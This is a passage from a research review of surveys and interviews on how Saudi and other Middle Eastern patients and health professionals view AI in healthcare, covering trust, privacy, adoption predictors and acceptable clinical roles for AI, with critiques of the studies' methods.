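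The patients had no settled view of who should decide on treatment. They gave an average rating of 3.15 to the statement that the AI should decide if it and the patient disagreed, and 3.18 to the statement that patients must choose between treatments themselves. Because these statements conflict, the similar averages suggest that most patients had not thought much about the question or that opinion was divided.

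*Assessment of Saudi Public Perceptions and Opinions towards Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 830 people in the Riyadh region in early 2024. Of these, 61.1% saw AI as a tool that helps health professionals and 12.5% thought it might replace them. These seem to have been alternative answers to a single question, so someone who chose the first might also have expected some replacement. Later papers nevertheless quote the 12.5% as the share who believe AI can replace a doctor. About half of respondents agreed that AI reduces medical errors, and 80.1% agreed that it helps professionals find information.

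By 2026, many people were using AI for their health without involving a professional. In *Predictors of Trust and Engagement in Personalized Healthcare*, Abusalih, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 627 adults between January and March, excluding health professionals and medical students. Nearly two-thirds used AI for health questions several times a week or more, overwhelmingly through chatbots. They used it to get initial treatment suggestions (76.9%), get lifestyle and nutrition advice (73.0%) and diagnose themselves (71.6%). Almost half (46.7%) used it to avoid paying for a consultation.

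These figures describe young, connected Saudis, since two-thirds of the respondents were students and only people who regularly used internet-enabled devices could take part. Other surveys had similar results, however. *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT for self-diagnosis* found that about two-thirds of adults in a convenience sample from the Western Region had used ChatGPT for health. In *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, a survey across several countries, 58.2% of respondents had used chatbots to identify the first symptoms of a disease. Most ChatGPT users and non-users in *Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts* still named traditional health authorities as their most common source of health information.

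The older surveys are therefore a poor guide to how many Saudis use AI today, but their findings on trust are less out of date. In Asir, respondents still rated ChatGPT only just above neutral for accuracy (3.17 out of 5) and safety (3.06), even though most had used it. People can use a chatbot without much confidence in it if it is free, quick and available at any hour.

Abusalih and colleagues found a moderate correlation between trust in AI and reliance on it (0.38), which corresponds to about 15% of the variation in reliance. They conclude that trust is the main determinant of reliance, and report that their regression explains 61% of the variation. But the other predictors they list are age, sex, education and income, none of which was significant, so these could not account for the difference.

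### Privacy, wrong advice and lost contact

Surveys often combine people's worries into one "risk" score. In the Asir survey, that score includes agreement that AI needs regulation, which 80.4% supported, but people keen to use AI might want regulation as much as people who are worried about it. Because separate figures are more informative, the table gives the average agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement in each survey that best matches each fear.

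| Respondents | Privacy | Errors or unsafe use | Loss of human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for scans, Riyadh, 2022 | 3.01 | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| Wearables survey, Saudi Arabia, 2024 | not asked | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Hospital patients, Jordan, 2025 | 3.18 | 3.81 | 4.25 |
| Adults in Asir, 2025–26 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.51 |

*Adoption barriers and facilitators of wearable health devices with AI integration* (Alzghaibi, 2025) surveyed 455 people, of whom 261 had a chronic condition. Two-thirds (66.8%) would trust an AI system's recommendations based on data from their own devices, but 66.4% feared that technical failures could cause wrong diagnoses or delays, and 64.6% feared a loss of human touch.

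These results deserve little weight. Between 60.0% and 68.6% of respondents agreed with each of the 18 statements, whether favourable or unfavourable. For example, 66.2% agreed that AI tools were safe without frequent appointments, while 61.5% agreed that professionals needed to supervise them. Such uniform figures suggest that some respondents agreed with whatever they read, although many people may hold mixed views.

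Privacy worries may depend on who would hold the data. In Asir, 63.6% agreed that ChatGPT may compromise data privacy. Jordanian patients were less worried that their medical data might be insecure (3.18) and slightly more worried that AI systems might share it without their consent (3.33). A person who types symptoms into ChatGPT gives new information to a foreign company, while a hospital already holds its patients' records. This may explain why privacy ranked higher in Asir.

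In *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 interview and focus-group studies with 528 participants. Privacy came up in 13 of the studies. In the only Saudi study, 29 patients discussed ChatGPT as a health coach for chronic disease. One said, "I am not confident enough in sharing my personal health data with ChatGPT". Other participants in the review feared that their data would stay online for ever or that companies would profit from it.

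AI can also offer privacy from other people. In a British study in the same review, patients from a Bangladeshi community valued a symptom checker because they could ask about sensitive matters without speaking to anyone. A patient might worry about what a company does with her data and still prefer a chatbot to a receptionist who knows her family. None of the Saudi surveys asked about this kind of privacy, although it could matter in a small town where patients know the clinic's staff.

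People fear wrong advice for several reasons. In Asir, 65.0% thought ChatGPT might give misleading information. Respondents to the wearables survey were asked about faulty devices. Better software would do little about two other concerns. In another Saudi survey, cited by Abusalih and colleagues, 63.7% doubted that they could describe their symptoms accurately to an algorithm. American patients in Hou and colleagues' review pointed to mistakes in their own medical records, from which an AI system might learn.

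People also worry about what happens after a mistake. Jordanian patients tended to agree that AI might override their doctor's judgement (3.75) and that a wrong AI decision would be hard to correct (3.47). According to Hou and colleagues, the Norwegian prostate patients described earlier forgave human errors more readily than AI errors. An AI tool might therefore lose trust faster than a doctor who made as many mistakes.

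The fear that AI will make care less personal varies most between surveys. It was the least common of the three fears in Asir, where 54.6% thought ChatGPT might reduce human interaction, and by far the strongest in Jordan. This may be because the Jordanian patients were in hospital and answered questions about AI in their own care. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home may not feel she has lost a consultation, especially if she would not have seen a doctor about it.

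The method probably widened the gap. In Jordan, a member of the research staff read the statements aloud. One was that human empathy remains important even when AI makes the diagnosis (4.39), and few people would disagree with that, especially when talking to a researcher. The statement about lost contact also specified "heavy reliance" on AI, which is more worrying than occasional use.

### Whether worried people stay away

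In Asir, 61.8% of respondents were willing to use ChatGPT and 63.6% were worried about their privacy. These figures add up to 125.4%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have been both willing and worried. The small coefficient for perceived risk is consistent with this overlap.

Fears were even less closely linked to readiness in Jordan. The correlation was −0.08 for privacy and other risks and 0.04 for empathy and human contact, neither distinguishable from zero. Patients who worried more about privacy and other risks trusted AI somewhat less (a correlation of −0.23) but were about as ready to accept it. The result for empathy is partly due to nearly everyone giving it a high score, which left little variation to correlate with readiness. The readiness score also included a preference for AI and the doctor reviewing a case together, which someone who values human contact could easily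 support.

Sobaih, Chaibi and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Patient Resistance to AI in Healthcare*, found much stronger links. The lead researcher works at a Saudi university, and Saudi universities funded the study, but the participants were Tunisian. The researchers interviewed 43 people and then surveyed 450 about three possible reasons for resisting AI. Resistance was most closely associated with feeling dependent on technology (a standardised coefficient of 0.620), followed by needing personal contact (0.515) and scepticism about AI's promises (0.222).

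The contrast with Jordan may come from the questions, since saying that you need to deal with a human being is closer to saying that you would resist a machine than saying that empathy matters is. The Tunisian sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited through colleagues, students, friends and relatives, and 32% of the survey respondents had doctorates. The figures cannot be applied to Saudi patients without a new survey.

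Dependence would be worth including in a survey. In Asir, 65.7% agreed that overreliance on ChatGPT weakens judgement, slightly more than the share who feared misleading information. Abusalih and colleagues classed 55.7% of their respondents as highly dependent on AI, and these people relied on it more. This is consistent with the Tunisian result if some people avoid AI because they fear becoming dependent, while others are dependent already. A survey that measured only current use would miss the concern of people who avoid AI and count use by dependent people as a success.

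### Age, sex, education and knowledge

The surveys disagree about which groups are most favourable to AI.

| Respondents | Age | Sex | Education | Knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients waiting for scans, 2022 | No clear difference after adjustment | No difference | No difference | No difference by self-rated AI knowledge |
| Obesity patients and professionals, 2023 | No difference | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
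| Public in Riyadh region, 2024 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No difference | Not reported |
| Adults in Asir, 2025–26 | Younger people more trusting and willing | No difference | Graduates more trusting, not clearly more willing | Awareness goes with willingness |
| Mostly young adults, early 2026 | No difference in reliance | No clear difference after adjustment | No difference | Not reported |
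| Hospital patients, Jordan, 2025 | Trust lower at 65 and over, readiness similar | No difference in readiness | Least educated less ready | Digital skill goes with readiness |

The table omits the wearables survey because its comparisons are unreliable. Alzghaibi writes that views did not differ by age, but the published results include no test for age. The test statistics for sex and chronic illness could not produce the reported p-values with 455 people, but fit a group of about 220. The abstract also describes people with chronic conditions as more favourable, although the difference was not statistically significant.

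Age differences in trust are clearest where researchers compared young adults with people well past middle age, which helps reconcile the seemingly conflicting results. In Asir, trust was 3.49 among people under 30 and 3.01 among those aged 50 and over. In Riyadh, Alharbi and colleagues found the lowest trust among patients aged 65 and over. Age accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust in Asir and, by a rough estimate, 8% in the Riyadh clinics.

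Alanzi and colleagues instead divided their respondents at 40, so a 42-year-old was in the same group as a 60-year-old. They also included only patients who knew of or used AI assistants, which, like the QR codes at the Riyadh clinics, probably hid part of any age gap. Abusalih and colleagues had few older respondents, since 67.8% were aged 18 to 24.

The Asir regression seems to contradict this account. Its coefficient for age is positive (0.14), so older people were more willing once awareness, trust and the other predictors were equal. The published figures make that effect of age doubtful. The youngest group scored 0.62 points higher than the oldest on awareness and 0.48 higher on trust. Multiplied by their raw coefficients, these differences predict a gap in willingness of 0.62 × 0.384 + 0.48 × 0.327 = 0.40 points, which leaves almost nothing of the observed 0.43-point gap for age to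 explain.

If Kandasamy and colleagues numbered their age groups from 1 to 4, the positive coefficient would give the oldest group an advantage of 3 × 0.118 = 0.35 points over the youngest and shrink the predicted gap to 0.05. Differences in education and perceived risk are very unlikely to make up the remainder. The simple comparison, in which younger people were more willing, is safer to rely on.

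Sex makes little difference in any of these surveys. This is one of the more secure findings, because it appears both in the Asir and Riyadh region samples, which were about 70% men, and among the patients waiting for scans, 71.5% of whom were women.

Education is harder to judge because most Saudi samples include few people with little schooling. In the 2024 public survey, 79.3% had been to university. The Jordanian sample was more mixed, and patients who had not finished high school scored 0.51 points lower on readiness than those with a bachelor's degree, with age, sex and digital skill held equal. High-school graduates scored 0.25 points lower than those with a bachelor's degree. A Saudi survey that reached more people with little education might find a similar gap. Staff in Jordan held the tablet and asked the questions, which makes it easier to include people who would not fill in an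 online form.

No survey tested what people knew about AI. The patients waiting for scans rated their own knowledge, Kandasamy and colleagues asked mainly about familiarity with chatbots, and Al-Dabbas and colleagues asked patients to rate their digital skill. A confident user could score well on all three without knowing that chatbots can make up medical facts.

This matters for the usual recommendation, which Kandasamy and colleagues share, to educate the public about AI in order to increase trust and willingness to use it. A good course might make people more willing to let ChatGPT explain a diagnosis they already have, but less willing to let it make one. People would then be safer even if their average willingness did not change.

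## What makes Saudi doctors and nurses willing to use AI

In Alrashed and Alsaheil's survey, Saudi health professionals who thought AI would improve their work were much more likely to say they would use it, while worry about risk made almost no difference. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi, 2026) reports that familiarity with AI matters most and that worry about risk does put professionals off. But the statement used to measure intention was really about the fear of being replaced. In interviews, clinicians often talk about slow systems, a lack of training and who would take the blame for a mistake.

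### Usefulness, ease of use and support

In March 2026, Alrashed and Alsaheil surveyed 197 allied health staff, 160 physicians, 89 administrators and 75 nurses. Intention to use AI averaged 4.04 out of 5, and 71.6% of respondents intended to use it. They rated AI highly for usefulness (4.13) and ease of use (4.06), known in UTAUT as performance expectancy and effort expectancy. They rated their employers' support lower (3.16), and only 37.0% considered it adequate.

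The table gives the regression coefficients for intention. An asterisk marks a figure that could be due to chance.

| One point higher on | Everyone | Physicians | Nurses | Administrators | Allied health staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.491 | 0.565 | 0.366 | 0.488 | 0.503 |
| Ease of use | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.302 | −0.071* | 0.209 |
| Social influence | 0.014* | 0.097* | −0.303 | 0.049* | 0.082* |
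| Institutional support | 0.067 | −0.053* | 0.247 | 0.211 | 0.053* |
| Perceived risk | 0.013* | 0.051* | 0.057* | −0.024* | 0.002* |

In every profession, the strongest predictor of willingness to use AI was how useful people expected it to be. This is close to common sense, since people have a reason to use a tool they think will improve their work.

Alrashed and Alsaheil did not include trust in their model. The figure for usefulness may reflect some of trust's influence, because a doctor who doubts a program's results is unlikely to expect it to improve her own. They also don't report how much of the variation in intention the model explains, and the published table still contains a drafting note about the missing figures. They cite only the original questionnaire's values for the reliability of their scales.

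### How support affects intention

Alrashed and Alsaheil used mediation analysis to test whether support is directly associated with the intention to use AI or works through beliefs about its usefulness and ease of use.

| | Total | Direct | Indirect, through usefulness and ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.182 | −0.053 | 0.235 |
| Allied health staff | 0.238 | 0.053 | 0.185 |
| Nurses | 0.341 | 0.247 | 0.094 |
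| Administrators | 0.284 | 0.211 | 0.073 |
| Everyone, as published | 0.242 | 0.137 | 0.105 |
| Everyone, averaging the four groups by size | 0.243 | 0.075 | 0.168 |

Among physicians, hospital support was associated with willingness to use AI only through how useful and easy to use they found it. Suppose a hospital connects a drug-warning program to its patient records and trains doctors to use it. The program becomes quicker to use and doctors see it catch mistakes, so they rate it as easier and more useful and become more willing to use it. Among physicians who gave AI the same ratings for usefulness and ease of use, those with more hospital support were no more willing to use it. The direct association (−0.053) was too close to zero to suggest that support discouraged them.

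The indirect figure is the link from support to usefulness times 0.565, plus the link from support to ease of use times 0.200. Alrashed and Alsaheil do not publish the two links from support. If they were equal, each extra point of support would be associated with scores about 0.31 points higher for both usefulness and ease of use, since 0.31 × (0.565 + 0.200) is roughly 0.24.

For nurses and administrators, most of the association was direct. Alrashed and Alsaheil suggest this may be because these groups are closer to decisions about staffing and equipment. Another possibility is that physicians can often choose their own tools, while nurses depend on what the ward provides.

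The researchers conclude that support works mainly indirectly, which is probably right for the sample as a whole, though not for nurses or administrators. Their whole-sample figures show a direct effect larger than the indirect one, but those figures are probably wrong. The direct effect in the mediation analysis should equal the coefficient for support in the regression, and it does in all four professions. For the whole sample, however, the mediation analysis gives 0.137 and the regression gives 0.067. The average across the four professions is 0.075, which is much closer to the regression.

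As with the Riyadh clinics, the order could also be reversed. A doctor who already finds AI useful may look for training and so learn more about what her hospital offers.

### The gap between intention and use

Although 71.6% of respondents intended to use AI, only 51.2% had ever used it. Alrashed and Alsaheil attribute this gap to hospitals that fail to provide resources and access.

The gap may understate how many people want to use AI but haven't. Some of the 51.2% who had used AI may have disliked it and decided not to use it again. Depending on how many did, between 20.4% and 48.8% of the sample intended to use AI but never had.

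The explanation is untested because the regression predicted intention, not use, so it could not show whether people with more support were more likely to have used AI. The differences between professions also do not fit the explanation well. Physicians gave their institutions the lowest average rating for support (3.02) but were the most likely to have used AI. Nurses rated support higher (3.38), yet only 40.0% had used it. Physicians may be using chatbots on their own phones, as many of the Saudi professionals in Philips' survey did when workplace tools were inadequate.

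Alrashed and Alsaheil also point out that 38.2% of respondents said their hospital paid little attention to AI. But only the 267 people who had used AI answered that question, so it cannot explain why the other 254 had not. Support could still affect use within a profession. The researchers could test this with their existing data by comparing use among nurses with more and less support.

### Nurses and social pressure

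Social influence, meaning encouragement or pressure from colleagues and managers, had no clear association with intention to use AI except among nurses, for whom the association was negative (−0.303, confidence interval −0.49 to −0.12). Alrashed and Alsaheil tested 20 coefficients across the four professions, so one could easily look significant by chance, but a p-value as low as the nurses' 0.001 would be unusual even among 20.

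The researchers suggest that nurses work in a hierarchy and may take encouragement as an order, and they advise hospitals not to rely on making AI compulsory. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not ask nurses for their reasons. Nurses' average score for social influence was also close to neutral (3.28), so most had probably not felt much pressure.

The result suggests that if two nurses have the same training and think equally well of an eye-screening program, the one whose supervisor keeps urging her to use it will be less keen. But a hospital that promotes a program will often provide some help with it too. If social influence and support both rise by one point, their direct coefficients nearly cancel out (−0.303 + 0.247 = −0.056), and the indirect effect of support would make the total slightly positive. Nurses may therefore be objecting to pressure that comes without help.

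Professionals give mixed answers when researchers ask them directly about social influence. In Al-Shahrani and colleagues' survey, 78.1% agreed that encouragement from colleagues made them more willing to adopt AI, and 84.9% considered senior management's support essential. Aljarboa and Miah (2020), in *Assessing the Acceptance of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, interviewed 12 Saudi general practitioners (GPs). Most said other people had no effect on their decision to use decision-support software, though several thought colleagues could. People may not notice how much others influence them, or may not like to admit it.

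Interviews in Jordan suggest why nurses might welcome a hospital's endorsement of an AI tool but resent pressure to use it. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and allied health staff. A cancer nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm". An intensive care nurse said that "nurses carry risk but not authority" and described how hard it would be to challenge a doctor who was following AI advice. A nurse in that position has good reason to be wary of being told to use a tool.

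The Saudi result needs a larger study because it comes from a convenience sample of 75 nurses. Better samples are possible, since *Balancing Benefits and Risks of AI Adoption in Nursing Practice* used stratified random sampling to survey 246 nurses at three hospitals in Al-Kharj, south of Riyadh. Evidence from elsewhere is also limited. *Nurses’ Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, a review of 20 studies, found less evidence on social pressure than on any other factor it covered.

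### A question about replacement

Al-Shahrani and colleagues surveyed 32 nurses, 30 administrators, 17 students, 10 physicians and 30 others. They recruited online and asked participants to pass the survey on to colleagues. Knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor of intention to use it (a standardised coefficient of 0.505), followed by usefulness (0.229) and perceived risk (−0.185). The coefficient for trust was close to zero (0.019).

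These results depend on how the researchers measured intention to use AI. They used a single statement: "Worries that AI might replace human experts reduce my willingness to use AI". Agreeing with it expresses reluctance, so the scores must be reversed (5 becomes 1, and so on) for a high score to mean high intention. Al-Shahrani and colleagues do not mention reversing them.

The average they publish, 3.48, is definitely not reversed. In total, 53.8% agreed or strongly agreed with the statement, and after reversal each of these people would score 2 at most. Even if everyone else scored 5, the average could not exceed

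0.538 × 2 + 0.462 × 5 = 3.39

The researchers describe the average of 3.48 as "cautious readiness to adopt AI", but it shows mild agreement that fear of replacement discourages people from using AI. Reversing the scale gives an average of 6 − 3.48 = 2.52, which is below the midpoint of 3.

They may still have reversed the answers before they ran the model. The coefficients have opposite meanings depending on whether they did.

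| Predictor | If they reversed the answers | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, 0.505 | Fear of replacement deters people who know AI less | Fear of replacement deters people who know AI more |
| Usefulness, 0.229 | It deters people who find AI useful less | It deters people who find AI useful more |
| Perceived risk, −0.185 | It deters people who see more risk more | It deters people who see more risk less |

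The reversed version makes more sense for risk, because people who worry about errors and privacy probably worry about replacement too. For knowledge and usefulness, either version is possible, since someone who knows what AI can do and finds it useful might have more reason to fear for her job. Al-Shahrani and colleagues recommend education as the best way to increase acceptance, but if they did not reverse the answers, their results are evidence against this recommendation. Their data are online, so another researcher could check whether the answers were reversed.

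Even reversed, the statement does not measure intention to use AI. A nurse might disagree with it because she plans to use AI every day, because she isn't worried about being replaced, or because she rejects AI for another reason, such as privacy. The survey had two other statements under the same heading, one about AI as an assistant and one about combining AI with professionals, but these don't measure intention either. More than 85% agreed with each, but the researchers left both out of the model.

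### Knowledge and the weak scales

The scales for usefulness and ease of use were also unreliable. Their Cronbach's alphas were 0.382 and 0.260, well below the 0.70 that researchers usually want. An alpha of 0.382 means that the average correlation between the four statements about usefulness was only about 0.13. One of the two statements about ease of use was about learning AI systems in general, and the other was about handling surgical robots after training. An administrator could confidently agree with the first without knowing how to answer the second.

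Unreliable scales tend to make an association look weaker than it is, and a more reliable predictor that overlaps with them can pick up part of the difference. This may help explain why the coefficient for knowledge was so much larger than the one for usefulness. Al-Shahrani and colleagues are wrong to write that knowledge had a larger effect than all the other factors combined, because the absolute values of the coefficients for usefulness, risk and social influence alone add up to 0.537, which is more than the coefficient for knowledge.

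It is also unclear which statements measure "knowledge". The researchers list five about familiarity with uses of AI, such as image analysis and chatbots. But the reliability figures they publish for this scale are possible only with two statements, and they do not say which two they used. At the same level of agreement between statements, two give the published composite reliability of 0.918, while five would give about 0.97.

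Respondents rated their own familiarity, as people in Asir did in the ChatGPT survey. The review *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Nursing* describes a study by Mariano and colleagues that tested knowledge instead. The 349 nurses, nursing students and teachers in Saudi Arabia answered an average of 7.37 out of 10 multiple-choice questions correctly. Those who knew more had more favourable attitudes, but the average attitude was almost neutral (3.06 out of 5), and many feared for their jobs.

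### Why the surveys disagree about risk

Worry about AI was common in both surveys. In Al-Shahrani and colleagues' sample, 73.1% were concerned about legal responsibility for AI errors, 68.1% about relying on AI in high-risk cases and 66.4% about privacy. Alrashed and Alsaheil's respondents averaged 3.29 out of 5 for perceived risk, and they worried more about wrong diagnoses and legal responsibility than about losing their jobs.

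The results probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different outcomes. Alrashed and Alsaheil asked about intention to use AI. Al-Shahrani and colleagues asked whether fear of replacement reduced willingness, so if they reverse-scored the answers, their coefficient for risk partly reflects the tendency of people with one worry to have others. The samples also differed, with physicians making up 31% of Alrashed and Alsaheil's sample but only 8% of Al-Shahrani and colleagues', which also included students.

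The figures are closer than they look, because both are compatible with a true value of −0.03, which would be trivial. Alrashed and Alsaheil's coefficient has a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The standard error that Al-Shahrani and colleagues report gives an interval from about −0.35 to −0.02.

Alrashed and Alsaheil's survey is better evidence on this point because it was larger and asked about intention more directly. Their practical conclusion is more doubtful, namely that emphasising safeguards will probably do less to increase adoption than showing that AI is useful and easy to use. A doctor can intend to use AI and still expect her hospital to make it safe first. If people who see serious risks are as keen to use AI as those who see none, their trust may also be poorly calibrated.

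### Why trust appears not to matter

Al-Shahrani and colleagues' respondents had fairly high trust in AI, averaging 4.12 out of 5. The researchers' own checks showed that the scales for trust, usefulness, ease of use and social influence overlapped so much that they barely measured separate things, so the coefficient of 0.019 for trust does not mean that trust is unimportant.

An invented example shows what such overlap can do. Suppose trust has a correlation of 0.45 with intention, usefulness has one of 0.52, and the two have a correlation of 0.85 with each other. The two-predictor formula used for the Riyadh clinics gives

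trust: (0.45 − 0.52 × 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.03

usefulness: (0.52 − 0.45 × 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.50

Trust and usefulness correlate almost equally with intention to use AI, even though trust seems irrelevant and usefulness crucial. The two overlapped less among the Jordanian hospital patients, and each contributed separately to readiness.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. The confidence intervals for trust (about −0.16 to 0.20) and usefulness (about 0.05 to 0.41) overlap, so the survey cannot show that usefulness matters more than trust.

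Trust may also have affected answers to the statement about replacement in opposing ways. A radiologist who trusts AI to read scans may be more willing to use it but also has more reason to think it could replace her. Al-Shahrani and colleagues offer another explanation, that trust increases intention to use AI by reducing perceived risk. They did not test this, and although they call it a hypothesis in their discussion, they present it as a finding in their conclusion.

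### What clinicians say they need

Interviews help explain ratings of usefulness and support. Aljarboa and Miah (2022), in *Discovering adoption barriers of Clinical Decision Support Systems in primary health care*, interviewed 30 GPs in Riyadh and Qassim about decision-support software, which may or may not use AI. All of them thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, but many expected it to take extra time. They already had to switch between several programs during a consultation, and another one would mean more typing while other patients waited. One preferred to write prescriptions on paper when the clinic was busy. Others complained of slow internet, systems that stopped working at peak times and technicians based far from the clinic.

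These complaints help explain why support might change physicians' opinions of AI. A program that freezes when the waiting room is full is not useful to a doctor, however accurate it was in testing. If the hospital fixes its network, the program becomes more useful even though it is no more accurate.

Nurses raise similar problems. Ramadan, Alruwaili and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitators and barriers to AI adoption in nursing practice*, held focus groups with 48 nurses at four healthcare facilities in Al-Kharj. (Al-Shahrani and colleagues mistakenly credit this study to Serbaya and colleagues.) The reasons to adopt AI included benefits to patients (85%), training (75%) and organisational support (70%). The barriers included technical problems (60%), patient privacy (55%) and fear of losing jobs (45%). Percentages from group discussions are only a rough guide, because a nurse may agree with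 colleagues without saying so. But job fears came up about as often in Jordan, where 12 of the 25 nurses interviewed for *Application of artificial intelligence in nursing practice* mentioned them. Twenty-one of the 25 welcomed AI because it could take over routine work and leave more time for patients.

Training is the most common request, but some nurses find AI helpful without much of it. *Nurses’ Perception of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Monitoring Systems* surveyed 246 nurses in Al-Ahsa about AI that monitors whether staff follow infection-control rules. Of these, 63.8% agreed that the system had improved their own compliance and 52.4% said they had not had adequate training, so at least 16% must have said both. Nurses still need training to recognise when a system is wrong.

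When Al-Shahrani and colleagues asked an open question about barriers, 69 people answered. They mentioned poor infrastructure, a lack of training materials in Arabic and having no chance to try AI for themselves. One wrote, "We hear about AI, but we never see it or use it". Others asked whether the doctor, the hospital or the technology company would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis.

The Jordanian interviews show why unclear responsibility could discourage doctors from using AI. If a patient comes to harm, a doctor who followed the AI's advice will probably be liable, and one who overrode it will have to explain why. Many participants said they would keep to conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended, until the law was clearer. Alrashed and Alsaheil, by contrast, found that perceived risk made no difference to intention to use AI. Both can be true, because a doctor may intend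 to use AI in general but refuse to rely on it for a particular decision.

Abu Assab and colleagues' participants also wanted evidence that AI worked locally. A cardiologist would not fully trust a tool without proof that it "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". An infectious disease specialist pointed out that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a program trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist noted that patients often don't mention herbal remedies, so a program could miss a dangerous interaction.

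Some of these clinicians described something close to calibrated trust. One was comfortable with AI flagging an abnormal heart trace but not choosing a drug. A neurologist trusted it more to find patterns in images than to work out why a patient had stopped taking medication. But 17 of the 22 worried that AI could sound certain when it was wrong, and a surgeon feared that junior doctors would not dare to question it. A junior emergency doctor, by contrast, thought AI could be reassuring, like "a silent supervisor". Junior doctors may welcome AI the most and also be the least able to spot its mistakes.

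Several participants were imagining AI they had never used. Jordan also has less digital infrastructure than Saudi Arabia, and some of its hospital wards still use paper. The participants' reasoning is useful for interpreting the Saudi surveys, but it does not show how common these views are among Saudi clinicians.

### From clinician to patient

The Norwegian men with prostate cancer trusted AI partly because they trusted the doctors who used it, so a doctor's confidence in a tool could well affect her patients' trust in it. There is more Saudi research on how patients influence clinicians. Aljarboa, Miah and Kerr, in *Perceptions of the adoption of Clinical Decision Support Systems*, list patients' confidence among five factors that affect whether Saudi clinicians accept decision-support software, along with usefulness, ease of use, support and diagnostic accuracy. The review *Artificial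 intelligence in nursing* reports that nurses in Saudi neonatal units said expectations of family-centred care affected how they saw AI tools.

Some of the 30 GPs thought patients lost confidence when the doctor turned to the computer. One worried about losing eye contact, which he thought helped him reach a better diagnosis. Another said some patients resented the ten minutes or so he spent entering their details, and that this affected their confidence in their care. These are doctors' impressions, since Aljarboa and Miah did not interview patients, and they concern typing as much as the software's advice.

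The main Saudi surveys cannot show whether confident doctors have confident patients, because they did not match patients' answers with those of the doctor they saw. Alharbi and colleagues surveyed only patients, while Alrashed and Alsaheil surveyed only professionals. Chaieb, Garrouch and Al-Ali (2023), in *Perceptions of the use and benefits of artificial intelligence applications*, surveyed 200 Saudi patients and professionals but combined their answers. Alanzi and colleagues reported separate results for obesity patients and professionals and found similar average trust in the two groups, but this could happen even if no patient knew what their own doctor thought of AI.

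Doctors may also hide their use of software to avoid annoying patients. The GP whose patients resented the typing tried to spend less time on it and to enter some of the data after they left. If decision-support software receives the data only after the consultation, it cannot advise him while the patient is there, and his patients cannot learn whether he trusts it.

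## Which uses of AI are accepted, and on what conditions

Saudi surveys show broad support for AI that helps a doctor and much less for AI that replaces one. Most surveys do not cover arrangements between these two, such as a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and a doctor approves it without seeing the patient. People who accept AI usually set conditions, above all that a human checks its output. How well these conditions protect patients depends on how clinics apply them.

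### Five roles for AI

A clinic that uses the eye-screening program from the earlier examples could give AI any of five roles, from least to most automated.

| Role | What happens in the eye clinic |
|---|---|
| Administrative help | Software books the visit and types up the notes |
| Second reader | A specialist reads the photographs, then the program checks them for missed disease |
| Recommendation | The program suggests a diagnosis, and a doctor who sees the patient decides |
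| Diagnosis with sign-off | The program makes the diagnosis, and a doctor approves it without seeing the patient |
| No doctor | The patient photographs her own eyes with a phone app and acts on the result |

The Saudi survey that best fits this scale is old. Alkhatieb and Subke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 205 Saudi physicians at two large Jeddah hospitals what role AI should have in diagnosis and treatment. Most (56.6%) wanted physicians to lead and AI to assist, while 34.6% thought AI could do the whole job independently under a physician's supervision. Only 2.9% thought it could replace physicians completely, and 5.9% saw no need for it.

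If physicians who chose a more automated role would also accept a less automated one, 94.1% would accept AI as an assistant and 37.5% would accept supervised AI diagnosis. The survey's term "auxiliary" covers both a second reader and a recommendation, so the answers do not show whether physicians preferred one over the other. Three-quarters of the physicians had not used clinical AI in the previous year. By 2026, two-thirds of the physicians in Alrashed and Alsaheil's survey had tried it, so opinions may have changed.

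The Al-Ahsa clinic's use of AI falls under diagnosis with sign-off. At the far end of the scale, people's behaviour differs from what physicians recommend. Most of the young adults in Abusalih and colleagues' survey had used AI to diagnose themselves without a doctor. A person can reasonably do this and still object to a hospital replacing its doctors, because the alternative to using a chatbot may be no consultation at all.

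An AI system's name is a poor guide to what it does. Middle East AI News' *Saudi to launch world’s largest AI physician clinical trial* (2025) reports that the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA), which regulates medical devices, approved a trial of an "AI physician" by the national AI company HUMAIN and the digital health company Lean. The trial's stated aims are better sleep, nutrition and physical activity. Agreeing to take an AI system's advice on sleep is very different from letting it diagnose chest pain.

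### Useful, but not a substitute

Alhindi, Almoqati and colleagues (2026), in *Public Knowledge and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Physicians in Saudi Arabia*, surveyed 303 adults online between February and April 2025. Of these, 62.7% thought AI in medicine would be beneficial, but 48.2% disagreed with using it as a partial substitute for human physicians. At least 10.9% therefore held both views, which are compatible because someone can want software to check her mammogram without wanting fewer radiologists.

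The remaining 51.8% did not necessarily support substitution, because the five-point scale had a neutral option. "Partial" is also vague. One respondent may have imagined AI renewing a prescription, and another may have imagined it treating her on alternate visits.

Alhindi and colleagues wanted 384 participants, enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points in a random sample. With 303, the margin would be 5.6 points, so the shortfall matters little. Recruiting through social media and community networks is a bigger problem. Although the survey was of the general public, 27.7% of participants worked in healthcare and about 80% had a degree.

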